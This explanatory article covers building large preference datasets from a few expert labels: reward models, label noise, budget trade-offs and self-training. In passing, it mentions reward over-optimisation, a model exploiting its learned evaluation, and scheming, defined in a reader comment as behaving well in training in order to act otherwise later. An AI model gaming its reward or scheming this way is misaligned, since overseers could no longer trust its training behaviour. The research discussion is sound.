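# Synthetic preference data from a small set of expert labels: how far one good annotator's judgement can be extended

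## Using a few expert labels to make a large preference dataset

Developers first train large language models to continue text, then train them further to give useful answers. Much of this later training uses comparisons between answers. A preference pair is a prompt with two candidate answers, one of which a labeller has marked as better. Enough of these pairs convey what a good answer looks like, even when nobody could write the standard down.

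Careful judgement is slow, so developers have looked for ways to produce a large preference dataset from a small amount of it. One way is to have a skilled person judge a small set of response pairs, then have a language model judge a far larger set as that person would. The person's judgements are called expert labels, the model is the labelling model, and its judgements are synthetic labels.

If a physician spends five minutes judging each pair of answers to health questions, she can label 500 pairs in about a week of full-time work. Labelling another 100,000 pairs would take her more than four years.

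Synthetic labels are also much cheaper. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates from the labour costs of an older dataset that a crowdworker's label costs about $1.30 a pair. A synthetic pair cost one to two cents, including the writing of the conversation. At those rates, 100,000 pairs cost $130,000 from crowdworkers and $1,000 to $2,000 from a model, and a physician charges more than a crowdworker. Models trained on the synthetic pairs improved quickly over the first few hundred dollars of spending and then levelled off. The synthetic labels weren't based on an expert's judgement, so the result applies to cheap labels in general and is only indirect evidence about extending an expert's labels.

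### From comparisons to a score

In the classic recipe the pairs go into a reward model, which learns to give any answer a score. The link between scores and comparisons is a formula that goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Write r(x,a) for the score of answer a to prompt x. Then

P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r(x,a) − r(x,b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

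Suppose a parent asks about a child's fever, and the reward model scores one answer 1.2 and the other 0.2. The difference is 1, and the sigmoid of 1 is 0.73, so the model predicts that a labeller will prefer the higher-scoring answer 73 times in 100. Equal scores give 0.50, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Only the difference enters the formula, so a score has no meaning by itself, and scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 0.73.

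Training adjusts the scores to fit the labels. For each pair, the loss is −log P(the chosen answer wins). If the labeller in the fever example chose the answer that scored 1.2, the loss is 0.31. If she chose the other, the loss is 1.31, and the training step moves the two scores closer together. The loss doesn't depend on who labelled the pair. If we mix the physician's 500 labels with 100,000 synthetic ones and weight them all equally, hers make up about 0.5% of the total.

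The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that the formula provides a tractable likelihood for comparisons but does not imply that human values are literally a single number. A probability of 0.73 can come from one physician who wavers, or from a hundred who are each certain but split 73 to 27. The reward model gives the same score in both cases, which matters when interpreting whose preference the score represents.

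The last part is the policy, the language model that developers train to score well under the reward model. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, gives the usual objective as the expected score minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. The penalty guards against over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the expert's own rating falls.

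Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the pairs, most often with direct preference optimisation (DPO). They face the same question of where to get the labels.

### The process in order

The process starts with the physician's verdicts on 500 pairs. The choice of pairs limits every later step. If none of them concerns drug interactions, for example, her labels won't show how she weighs one. A prudent developer also keeps some of her verdicts out of the next step, for checking.

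The labelling model can use the expert's verdicts as examples in its prompt, be trained on them, or follow a rubric, which is a list of criteria that she writes or approves. Some methods that train the model on her verdicts then train it further on its own labels. The model returns a choice for each of the 100,000 pairs, sometimes with a probability.

Filtering removes labels that look unreliable. Nvidia's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a simple check in which the model judges each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and the pair is kept only if both verdicts match. Banerjee and colleagues had their labelling model judge each pair 32 times, with the answers in random order, and took the majority verdict. On helpfulness questions, 91.9% of the votes agreed with the majority. They add that such consistency does not show agreement with people. The physician's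 case shows why, since a labelling model that always prefers the longer answer would pass both checks.

The reward model is trained on the remaining pairs, and the policy is trained on the reward model's scores. The physician therefore influences the policy only indirectly, because a model labelled the pairs based on its interpretation of the physician's 500 choices.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows the first four steps at full scale. Liu and colleagues started from public preference pairs and had people verify a small part of them under a strict protocol. These annotators could use search engines and language models but had to make the final judgement themselves. Liu and colleagues call the human-verified labels gold and the synthetic ones silver.

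Their first stage ran for eight rounds and gathered about a million pairs. In each round they trained a reward model on silver labels, tested it on gold ones, and retrieved unverified pairs similar to those it did poorly on. They retrieved up to eight for each pair the model ranked wrongly and 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, for each pair it ranked correctly, where p is the Bradley-Terry probability the model gave to the correct answer. A p of 0.73 therefore meant three new pairs. A group of language models then labelled the new pairs, using similar gold pairs as examples. In the second stage, reward models from the first stage and other language models filtered tens of millions of pairs without human labelling. Of the 40 million pairs in the collection, 26 million went into the final training set.

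In the developers' own tests, the largest of the resulting reward models beat every earlier open one on seven benchmarks. Based on their ablations, they attribute part of the gain to the human annotation. This is a less pure example of extending expert labels than the physician's case, because the public pairs already had labels, some of them human, and much of the work was correcting those labels.

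### Three claims about the result

Suppose the developer now announces that the health assistant has learned from expert preferences. This could mean three different things, and people often present evidence for one as evidence for the others.

One claim is that, for pairs the physician never saw, the labelling model picks the answer she would have picked. To test this, the developer draws a sample from the 100,000 pairs, asks her to judge it without seeing the model's labels, and counts how often they agree.

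Another assumption is that the expert can stand in for the average labeller, meaning that her verdicts match the typical verdict of a stated population. The developer has to state the population because the expert may agree with other physicians but not with patients, or with patients in one country but not in another. More of her own labels cannot show whether she matches that population, so the developer needs its members' verdicts on the same pairs.

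The remaining claim is that the reward model stays accurate on material that differs from its training data in prompt, subject, difficulty or the source of the answers. We can test this by having the expert annotator judge such material and comparing her verdicts with the reward model's ranking.

An expert's preferences may be atypical even if the labelling model copies them accurately. Suppose the physician prefers short answers that name the warning signs and tell the reader when to go to hospital, while most patients prefer longer, more soothing ones. A labelling model that matches her on 95 pairs in 100 will reproduce her disagreement with patients across 100,000 pairs. The reverse also happens. She and the patients may agree on nearly every pair, but the labelling model learns a crude rule from her examples, such as "prefer the answer with more medical terms", and so fails to match either's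 preferences.

The labels can copy the expert's judgement accurately and the reward model can still fail later. All 100,000 pairs might concern common complaints in adults, with answers from a single older model. The labels are accurate, and the reward model ranks such answers well. Then the policy starts to write confident paragraphs about doses for infants, with invented references, and the reward model gives them high scores because its training data contained nothing like them. The physician's agreement with patients about coughs and back pain does not prevent this error.

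A reward model can learn the physician's preferences even if many of its training labels are wrong. A labelling model that flips one verdict in five at random would fail any strict test of copying her. But if she would choose the first answer in a pair with probability 0.73, the labelling model still chooses it with probability 0.64 (0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.27). On average the labels favour the answer she prefers, so a reward model trained on enough of them can recover her ranking, perhaps on new subjects too. This works only if the errors are random, because systematic errors do not cancel out however many labels the developer collects. And a reward model that matches the physician on every subject may still be wrong on all of them about what patients want.

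### Where the strategy came from

Early reinforcement learning from human feedback depended on paid labellers. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) thanks its contractors for the data that trained its agents, and OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) calls its contractors' data essential. According to *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022), OpenAI hired 40 labellers through Upwork and Scale AI for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. InstructGPT's reward model learned from comparisons of responses to 33,000 prompts.

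In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) used a language model instead of people to compare answers for harmlessness. They first wrote 16 principles about harm. For each pair of answers to a provocative prompt, they drew one principle at random and asked the model to choose between the answers in a multiple-choice question, preceded by a few worked examples. The model's probabilities for the two options served as the label. The researchers mixed the resulting 182,831 synthetic comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and left the rest of the pipeline unchanged. They described their aim as less but higher-quality human supervision. The physician's 500 pairs rest on the same reasoning, although the human input in *Constitutional AI* was a set of written rules.

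Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm. The comparison was not quite even, because these workers were told to prefer answers that engaged with the question over evasive ones, while workers had tended to reward evasion when the older human labels were collected.

Nvidia came closer to building a large preference dataset from a few expert labels with Nemotron-4 340B. Nvidia reports that it used about 20,000 human-annotated examples in the whole alignment process, and that over 98% of the alignment data, counting demonstrations and preference pairs together, was synthetic. Half of the 20,000 were demonstrations for fine-tuning. The other half, a set of preference judgements called HelpSteer2, trained a reward model that predicts separate scores for five qualities of an answer, such as correctness and verbosity, instead of a single Bradley-Terry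 score. That reward model then ranked new answers from Nvidia's own models, and the last rounds of training used 300,000 preference examples, most of them synthetic.

Nvidia first used a general language model as the judge, then switched to a reward model trained on the 10,000 human judgements after comparing the two on the hardest chat pairs of a public benchmark. The general model picked the right answer 54% of the time, close to chance, and the reward model 87%. The two judges differed in more than their training labels, so the whole gap can't be attributed to HelpSteer2. Still, the result is an early sign that a modest set of human labels can produce a better labeller. By the end of 2024, *ALMA* reported coming close to a commercial-grade chat model with under 1% of the usual human annotation.

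### What developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Few developers publish figures that show how common the strategy has become. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* names human trainers and synthetic data among its sources, and its GPT-5.2 summary under the EU's AI Act lists much the same categories. The law firm Goodwin (2026) reviewed OpenAI's and Anthropic's California statements and judged that they appear designed to satisfy the statute without revealing anything about individual datasets.

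Open-model developers disclose more, and their figures don't all support the same conclusion. Nvidia trained the reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) on 82,000 preference pairs. About 50,000 of these, or 60%, came from the human-annotated datasets HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3. The generated pairs included some that were deliberately difficult, in which a strong model wrote the bad answer and a weaker model wrote the good one.

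The reward model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) was trained on HelpSteer3, human votes from the public comparison site Arena, and a synthetic blend on safety. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses that mixture. Neither paper gives the proportions, and they would not show how many judgements the reward model went on to make. Nano's reward model is itself a language model that writes out an assessment before it scores two answers, and it made 2,048 such comparisons at every step of the policy's training (128 prompts with 16 answers each). All the verdicts the policy received came from this model, though people supplied many of the labels it was trained on. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a similar reward model also picks the best of several machine-written chat answers for use as demonstrations. Human collection has continued, since *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) mentions newly collected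 preference data in its alignment blend, though it gives no count.

By contrast, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists no human-labelled component in the preference data for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. The roughly 260,000 pairs comprise 125,000 with labels from a GPT judge, 10,000 multi-turn pairs built from synthetic conversations, and 125,000 in which the preferred answer comes from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Nobody compares the answers in this last group, and the label records only which model wrote each one. *Olmo 3* (2025) treats training on preference pairs as a way to gain capability from the contrast between better and worse answers, whereas earlier work used it mainly to match human preferences.

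## Whether few careful labels beat many rough ones

A developer could buy thousands of labels from crowdworkers for the price of the physician's 500. Which is better depends partly on how much data a model needs before it behaves as people want. In 2022 the alignment researcher Jacob Hilton asked for a carefully reasoned answer to that question, because he thought it should affect what researchers work on now. If a model needs a great deal of data, the developer must delegate the labelling, prepare training materials and quality control, and guard against labellers who introduce errors on purpose. If it needs little, people can scrutinise every example, perhaps with the public involved. Most developers will collect some of each kind of label, so Hilton also asked how likely a model is to turn out well under a given trade-off between the number of labels and their quality.

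He saw several reasons why a small amount might be enough. Larger models learn from fewer examples, especially after pretraining, their initial training on text. Data quality may matter only in the last few rounds of training. In principle, a model could also learn from unlabelled text how people evaluate answers, and then need only a few labels to adopt that evaluation as its objective.

On the other side, a reward conveys very little information per attempt, and models trained from scratch need tens or hundreds of millions of attempts to master simple video games. A model that has learned how people evaluate it may exploit the evaluation, so developers may prefer methods that need more human data. As models do more specialised work, specifying what good work is may also take more information.

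One commenter thought a few hundred hours of human feedback was a reasonable target. At five minutes a pair, 300 hours gives 3,600 comparisons. Hilton replied that existing projects used thousands of hours, and that developers could afford far more if they had to.

The sharper disagreement was over whether to treat alignment as a matter of data quality at all. Hilton thought that if the training data always favours good behaviour over bad, the training objective is right. The same commenter objected that even perfect labels would secure good behaviour only in situations like those in the training data, and that a developer can't add good generalisation afterwards. Another pointed out that many policies, some good and some bad, fit any given dataset equally well. Hilton agreed that data quality doesn't guarantee robustness, but regarded robustness as a separate part of the problem.

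### Labels that point to what a model already knows

The main argument for a small set of labels is that they can elicit knowledge a model already has. A pretrained model was trained on textbooks, patient forums and corrections of bad medical advice, so it may already represent the difference between an answer a careful physician would approve and one she wouldn't. If it does, the labels only have to pick out this distinction from the others the model represents, such as long versus short or formal versus casual.

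A simple calculation shows how few labels this could take. Suppose the model represents K candidate rules for choosing between answers, one of which is the physician's. A rule that disagrees with her on a share d of pairs has a chance of (1 − d)^n of matching her on n pairs drawn at random, so the expected number of such rules that match all n labels is at most K(1 − d)^n. With a million candidates and 200 error-free labels, fewer than 0.001 rules that disagree with her on at least 10% of pairs are expected to remain. Rules that disagree with her on only 2% of pairs are harder to exclude, and even 500 labels could leave about 40 of them.

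The calculation also makes the commenters' objection precise. If a rule differs from the physician's only on infants' doses, d is zero on a set of pairs about adults, and she can't rule it out however many of those pairs she labels. And if no rule in the model matches hers, because her judgement depends on medical reasoning that the model can't do, her labels can't identify one.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known test of this argument. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no preference data. On 300 test prompts, crowdworkers rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, and equal to or better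 than those of an OpenAI model trained on human feedback in 65%. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, using up to 16 times as many examples did not improve a score given by ChatGPT, while filtering the examples for quality raised it by half a point on a six-point scale.

*LIMA* used demonstrations, so it bears only indirectly on preference labels. It also measured success mostly by which answer a judge preferred, and later work found that this missed improvements in reasoning. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) fine-tuned several models on increasing numbers of examples and scored them on tasks with right answers. Formatting errors mostly disappeared within 100 examples, but accuracy kept rising as a power of the number of examples because the models kept getting better at reasoning.

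They also trained one model on the *LIMA* examples and another on 1,000 maths problems. The LIMA-trained model solved 14.7% of the test problems and the maths-trained model 46.5%, but when GPT-4o compared their answers side by side, it preferred the LIMA-trained model's on 84.4% of problems. On questions that require several steps of fact-finding, GPT-4o mostly preferred the more accurate model. The maths result is still a warning for anyone who uses a general model to label pairs, because a judge that prefers a chatty style to a correct answer will repeat that error in every batch.

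Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to settle the dispute by measuring how much information a model needs. They defined the complexity of a task T at performance δ, given a model with weights θ, as

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that, with access to θ, scores at least δ on T.

If a short program can adapt a model to a task that would otherwise need a very long program, the model already contained most of what the task requires. Nobody can compute the exact length of the shortest such program, but any working program sets an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested models on maths, translation and following instructions, and found that programs of 151 kilobytes could adapt them to perform strongly on some of these tasks. Models fresh from pretraining often needed programs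 of megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best performance, and further training reduced this by several orders of magnitude.

On this account both sides were partly right, since the knowledge can be present after pretraining and still take a lot of data to bring out. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, so the physician's 500 verdicts carry at most 63 bytes. The text of the pairs adds some information, but the labelling model must already contain nearly everything else it needs. This favours starting from a model that has had training beyond pretraining, as most developers do.

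### What a noisy label is worth

Elicitation explains why a small set might be enough. It doesn't show that a small careful set is better than a large rough one, and for random errors the arithmetic favours the large one. If the physician would choose the first answer in a pair with probability p, a labeller who reverses her choice at random with probability e chooses it with probability

½ + (1 − 2e)(p − ½).

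At an error rate of e, her average lean towards one answer is multiplied by 1 − 2e. The random scatter in an average of n labels falls only with the square root of n, so making up for the weaker lean takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels. Each noisy label is therefore worth about (1 − 2e)² of a clean one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a version of DPO designed for noisy labels corrects the training loss by dividing it by the same 1 − 2e, so nothing can be learned at an error rate of one half, where the divisor is zero.

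With $10,000, the developer could buy 500 expert labels at $20 each or 10,000 crowd labels at $1 each. The expert price is realistic, since *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) paid its expert annotators $250 an hour, or about $21 for a five-minute judgement. If 2% of the expert labels are wrong, they are worth 500 × 0.96², or about 461 clean labels. If 25% of the crowd labels are wrong, they are worth 10,000 × 0.5², or 2,500 clean labels, more than five times as many. The 25% is also realistic, since *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites it as the usual rate of disagreement between human labellers, though some of that disagreement is not error.

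The formula is most accurate for close calls and overstates the crowd's advantage on clear ones. If the physician would choose the same answer 95 times in 100, a clean label varies very little, and random errors do more damage by comparison. A fuller calculation then makes the expert labels equivalent to about 345 clean labels and the crowd labels to about 600, a much smaller advantage for the crowd than the formula gives.

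Synthetic labels strengthen the case for quantity. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), a language model's labels matched people's votes on 68% of pairs from a public comparison site. If we take the votes as correct and the model's errors as random, a synthetic label is worth about 0.13 of a clean one. Banerjee and colleagues reported costs of up to two cents a label. At that price, $10,000 buys 500,000 labels, worth about 66,000 clean ones. If random error were the only problem, buying synthetic labels would be a better use of the money than hiring a physician.

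Having several crowdworkers vote on each pair usually doesn't make sense either. If three workers each err 25% of the time, their majority vote is wrong 16% of the time, and the resulting label is worth 0.47 of a clean one. If the same three workers each label a different pair, their labels are together worth 0.75 of a clean one. *Don't Label Twice* (2024) similarly proves that, for finding the more accurate of two classifiers, the money is best spent on labelling more items once each. The proof allows for quite complicated errors, but the paper notes that it fails when the errors systematically favour the worse classifier or when new items are expensive.

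Experiments mostly confirm that reward models tolerate random errors. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained on 300,000 comparisons with labels drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry formula, so that 33.6% differed from their noise-free versions. Learning followed the same trend as with clean labels, though less closely, and probably needed more comparisons before it did so. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 0.804 on a standard benchmark when a quarter of its training labels were replaced with random ones, and 0.757 when half were. It fell close to chance, at 0.532, only when all the labels were random. But *Similarity as Reward Alignment* cites studies in which Bradley-Terry reward models deteriorated once more than 10% of labels were wrong.

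### Errors that more labels never remove

Suppose instead that the crowd is consistently wrong on 10% of pairs, because most workers prefer a reassuring answer that leaves out a warning sign. Training on another 10,000 of their labels will only reinforce this error, and the reward model will still rank about one pair in ten wrongly.

An overall error rate doesn't show whether errors are spread evenly or concentrated on certain pairs. A crowd can be wrong on 25% of labels because every worker makes occasional mistakes. It can also reach 25% by being wrong 90% of the time on a tenth of the pairs and about 18% of the time on the rest. Repeat labels won't expose the problem, because nine out of ten workers agree on the wrong answer for the bad pairs. Someone with better judgement has to notice it. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes disagreement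 in preference data as concentrated on complex or ambiguous prompts, which is a reason to expect uneven errors.

A toy model shows how the two kinds of error trade off. The error from having too few labels is 2/√n, where n is the number of clean labels that the purchased labels are equivalent to. Using the crowd adds a fixed 10%. The prices and random error rates are the same as before.

| Budget | Error with expert labels | Error with crowd labels |
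|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 29% | 23% |
| $10,000 | 9% | 14% |
| $100,000 | 3% | 11% |

The crowd is the better purchase up to about $2,800, and the expert is better above that. The exact threshold has no significance, because it depends on the invented figure of 2/√n. In this model, a threshold exists if and only if the crowd has a systematic error that the expert lacks. The case for experts therefore depends on systematic error, and an expert who only makes fewer random mistakes is rarely worth twenty times the price.

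Experts make systematic errors too, and adding crowd labels to theirs doesn't generally cancel the errors in either set. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) argues that a mixture of two biased data sources generally can't give an estimate that converges on the truth.

In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026), classifiers trained on 1,497 human labels beat classifiers trained on the same number of synthetic labels by 2.9 to 3.3 points of F1, a measure that counts both missed and false detections. With 7.6 times as many synthetic labels, the gap narrowed to between 1.1 and 2.3 points. If these were yes-or-no labels with random errors, 7.6 times as many would make up for an error rate of up to about 32%. Since a gap remained, either the language model's error rate was higher than that or some of its errors were systematic.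 The synthetic labels cost less than 70 cents in total, so they may still be good value even with slightly lower F1.

### An experiment on how to divide the budget

In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) tested the trade-off on seven public language tasks, each reduced to a yes-or-no decision, such as whether an answer to a science question is correct or whether a sentence is grammatical. The strong labels were the correct answers that came with the datasets. To produce the weak labels, they fine-tuned a small model with half a billion parameters on 8,000 correctly labelled examples and had it label up to 50,500 new ones.

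They priced a strong label at $1 in a fictitious currency and a weak label at 50 cents, 10 cents or 1 cent. These prices leave out the 8,000 correct labels used to build the weak labeller, which would have cost more than most of the budgets tested. A developer with only the physician's 500 labels couldn't build a weak labeller this way and would have to start from a model that already judges health answers reasonably well.

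Mallen and Belrose trained Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters. In their main method, they trained it on weak labels until its performance on held-out weak labels stopped improving, then did the same with a separate set of strong labels. The budget also covered the held-out labels. They varied the share of the budget spent on each kind of label and found three regimes. With weak labels at 10 cents each and results averaged over five tasks, buying only weak labels was best at budgets up to $64. Between $256 and $1,024, a mixture beat either kind alone, and from $1,024 upwards, buying only strong labels was best.

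The explanation is close to that of the toy model. Weak labels are right more often than not, so at first they improve the model cheaply. Once the model has learned most of what it can from them, additional money is better spent on strong labels. A developer who can afford enough strong labels for the model to stop improving doesn't need weak ones.

The following figures are averages over three of the tasks, with weak labels at 10 cents.

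| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With a budget of $257, the best mixture had roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 strong ones. The strong labels were about a tenth of the total but took slightly more than half the money. With $1,025, only about 4% of the money went on weak labels. Cutting the price of a weak label to 1 cent raised the best accuracy from 60% to 70% with a $17 budget, but made no difference at $257 or above. We would expect this if the model could learn only a limited amount from weak labels.

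Including two worked examples in each training prompt raised accuracy from 70% to 75% at a budget of $65. Whether those examples were labelled correctly made little difference, whereas the quality of the labels used for training mattered a lot. At $257, using the strong labels for the cases where the model was least certain after the weak stage raised accuracy from 77% to 79%. This gain is within the variation between runs, and the method requires the expert to wait until the weak stage is finished.

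Model size also matters. On a set of exam questions, 1,024 strong labels didn't reliably bring out what an 8-billion-parameter model knew, but 256 brought out most of what a 70-billion-parameter model knew. GPT-4o-mini reached about 92% accuracy with 16 examples, though Mallen and Belrose caution that its earlier further training may have made exam questions especially easy for it. If the trend holds, the same number of expert labels will achieve more as models improve, and rough labels will help at lower budgets than before.

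Other researchers have since found similar patterns. *How Many Labels Does a Language Need?* (2026) sorted news articles in African languages by topic and tested adding labelled articles from other languages. The added articles made the first 25 to 100 labels in the target language as useful as several times that many, but reduced accuracy once there were more than a few hundred target-language labels. Although a strong model can outperform the weak labeller whose labels it was trained on, *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that models trained on weak labels still do worse than models trained on correct ones.

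None of these tasks involves preferences, and Mallen and Belrose say it is unclear how far their tasks resemble work that challenges human experts. Their strong labels are correct by definition, but when a physician judges two acceptable answers, there may be no answer key to check against. They also couldn't test what it takes to exceed 99% accuracy, which a health assistant would need on dangerous questions. Readers of the paper asked for a cleaner series of models of different sizes, for preference data on difficult multi-step tasks, and for human labellers, because a weak model and a tired crowdworker may make different mistakes. One reader also limited the conclusions to models that aren't scheming, which means deliberately behaving well in training in order to do something else later.

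## Extending the expert's choices to new pairs from examples

The physician's 500 labels show which answers she prefers, but not why. A developer who wants labels for another 100,000 pairs can train a model on hers, have it guess her choice on each new pair, and then train again on the guesses. This method, called self-training, dates from the 1960s.

A model can learn from its own guesses about new pairs because the pairs contain information about answers, even though the guesses can't contain more information about the physician than her 500 verdicts did. Suppose the model has learned that she prefers answers that name warning signs. It will be confident about new pairs in which only one answer names them. If the answers that name warning signs also tend to give advice suited to the patient's age, a model trained on the confident pairs can learn that such advice is also a mark of a good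 answer, and can then judge pairs in which neither answer names a warning sign. Mistakes can spread in the same way. If the answers with warning signs also tend to be longer, the model may learn to prefer length.

### Training on confident guesses

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, tested the method on 700,000 preference pairs from eight public datasets. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on a sixteenth of the labelled pairs and hid the labels on the rest. The model reads a prompt with two answers and predicts the letter of the better one. The probability it gives that letter serves as its confidence.

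The model then labelled all the hidden pairs. He and colleagues kept the labels with a confidence of at least 0.8, added them to the original ones, and trained a fresh copy of Llama 3 on the combined set. They did this three times, relabelling the hidden pairs with the improved model in each round. They consider the threshold essential, because a model trained on all of its own guesses would be no better than before.

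The scores below are from RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs with a known better answer, on which guessing gives 50%.

| Stage | Original labels | Model's own labels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 52.0% |
| Original labels only | 43,750 | 0 | 68.8% |
| Round 1 | 43,750 | 51,400 | 79.0% |
| Round 2 | 43,750 | 247,000 | 82.8% |
| Round 3 | 43,750 | 308,000 | 84.2% |
| All original labels | 700,000 | 0 | 86.2% |

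With 175,000 original labels and no self-training, the same model scored 83.7%, so self-training helped it about as much as quadrupling the labels. Self-training the reward model also led to a better policy. He and colleagues used a smaller model, Gemma with 2 billion parameters, to label data for training a policy. GPT-4's rating of that policy rose from 1.76 to 2.29 on a ten-point scale when the labels came from the self-trained version, though both ratings are very low.

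A seed of 43,750 labels is almost 90 times the physician's 500. He et al. warn that a model trained on too few labels may make poor predictions at the start and carry its errors into later rounds. The results for Gemma, which started with 175,000 labels, show that an error can also persist with a large seed. On a group of chat questions where simpler answers tend to be right, Gemma's score fell from 50% to 36%. He et al. attribute the fall to a preference for long answers, which helps on a different group of chat questions. Three rounds of self-training left the score at 36%, and even the full set of original labels raised it only to 37.5%. The larger Llama model recovered on these questions, from 41% to 59%.

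They also tried PairRM, a small model that other researchers had already trained to compare answers, and gave it no original labels. Its average score rose from 58% to 70%, and its safety score rose from 40% to 89%. No new human judgement about safety went into this training, so the improvement must have come from what PairRM had already learned and from the text of the new pairs. The improvement is useful to a developer, but it isn't evidence that self-training copies a particular person's judgement.

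### What a confidence filter discards

Suppose the first model trained on the physician's verdicts makes the choice she would make on 80% of the 100,000 new pairs. The developer keeps the 40% of pairs on which the model is most confident, and 92% of those labels are right. Of the labels on the other 60% of pairs, 72% are right, since 0.4 × 0.92 + 0.6 × 0.72 = 0.80.

| | Pairs | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
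| Kept | 40,000 | 36,800 | 3,200 |
| Discarded | 60,000 | 43,200 | 16,800 |
| All | 100,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 |

The filter cuts the error rate from 20% to 8% by dropping the cases where the physician was most needed, but it doesn't make the model better at judging answers. The discarded pairs contain 84% of the errors. One such pair might concern a feverish child, with both answers recommending a doctor's visit but only one getting the timing right. A reward model trained on the kept pairs will see few comparisons of this kind.

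Filtering helps in self-training because a model's own errors aren't random. They follow from what the model has learned, so training on them reinforces the same mistakes. If the errors were random, filtering would be wasteful. By the earlier rule, a label with error rate e is worth (1 − 2e)² of a clean one, so the full set would be worth 36,000 clean labels and the filtered set about 28,000.

The discarded pairs are also the best place to spend more of the physician's time. If she judges 500 of them, she will correct about 140 labels, compared with about 40 if she judges 500 of the kept pairs.

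All of this depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when it gives a probability of 0.8. He et al. found that Gemma was underconfident in the middle of the probability range after its first training and much better calibrated after three rounds. But good calibration on average doesn't rule out confident errors on particular subjects. If the physician never labelled a pair about infants' doses, the model may apply a rule it learned from pairs about adults' doses and be 99% sure of the wrong answer, in which case the filter will keep that label.

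### Making pairs that are easy to label

*West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) constructs pairs that a model can label with little doubt, instead of discarding doubtful ones. The policy writes 64 answers to a prompt, and a model trained on human labels picks the best and the worst of them to form a synthetic preference pair.

Comparing every pair of answers would take 2,016 comparisons per prompt. Pace and colleagues instead ran a knockout tournament, which takes 94. After the first round, the winners compete among themselves until one is left, and so do the losers.

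They also prove a lower bound on the probability that the selected label is right. Suppose the model's estimate of the probability that the labeller prefers one answer to another is never wrong by more than ε. Among all the answers the policy could write, there should be two where the labeller is certain to prefer one to the other, so the model's estimate for that pair is at least 1 − ε. With enough answers to choose from, the pair that the method selects has an estimate at least as high. The true probability can be lower than the estimate by at most ε, so the selected label is right with a probability of at least 1 − 2ε. If ε is 0.1, this is at least 80%.

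The guarantee is weak because the error bound ε must hold for every answer. If the model gives a probability of 0.9 to an answer with a confident but wrong infant dose, where the physician would give 0.1, then ε is at least 0.8 and the guarantee is empty. Searching through many answers can make this worse, because the winner may be the one the model overrates most. Pace and colleagues recognised this risk but saw no sign of it with up to 64 answers.

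In the main experiment, the researchers used Reddit posts with pairs of summaries that people had compared. They trained T5, an 11-billion-parameter model, on half of the roughly 64,000 human labels, then added an equal number of synthetic pairs. To measure the effect on summaries, they had each reward model pick the best of 64. A separate model trained on other human labels then compared that pick with an ordinary summary from the same policy.

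| Training labels | Agreement with people's choices | Win rate of the picked summary |
|---|---|---|
| Half the human labels | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Plus two random answers, labelled by the model | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Plus the best answer and a random one | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Plus the best answer and the worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Self-training without a confidence filter made the reward model slightly worse, in line with He and colleagues' warning. Pairing the best- and worst-ranked answers helped about as much as adding the other half of the human labels, and sometimes more. The gains were smaller when the ranking model was less accurate, as on a dataset about helpfulness.

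Pace and colleagues think part of the gain comes from who wrote the summaries. People had mostly compared summaries unlike the policy's, whereas the synthetic pairs contained the policy's own summaries, which the reward model would later score. When they repeated the process with an improved policy, the reward model improved less on the human-labelled pairs but became better at picking the policy's best summaries. A reward model can therefore become more useful without matching people's choices more closely.

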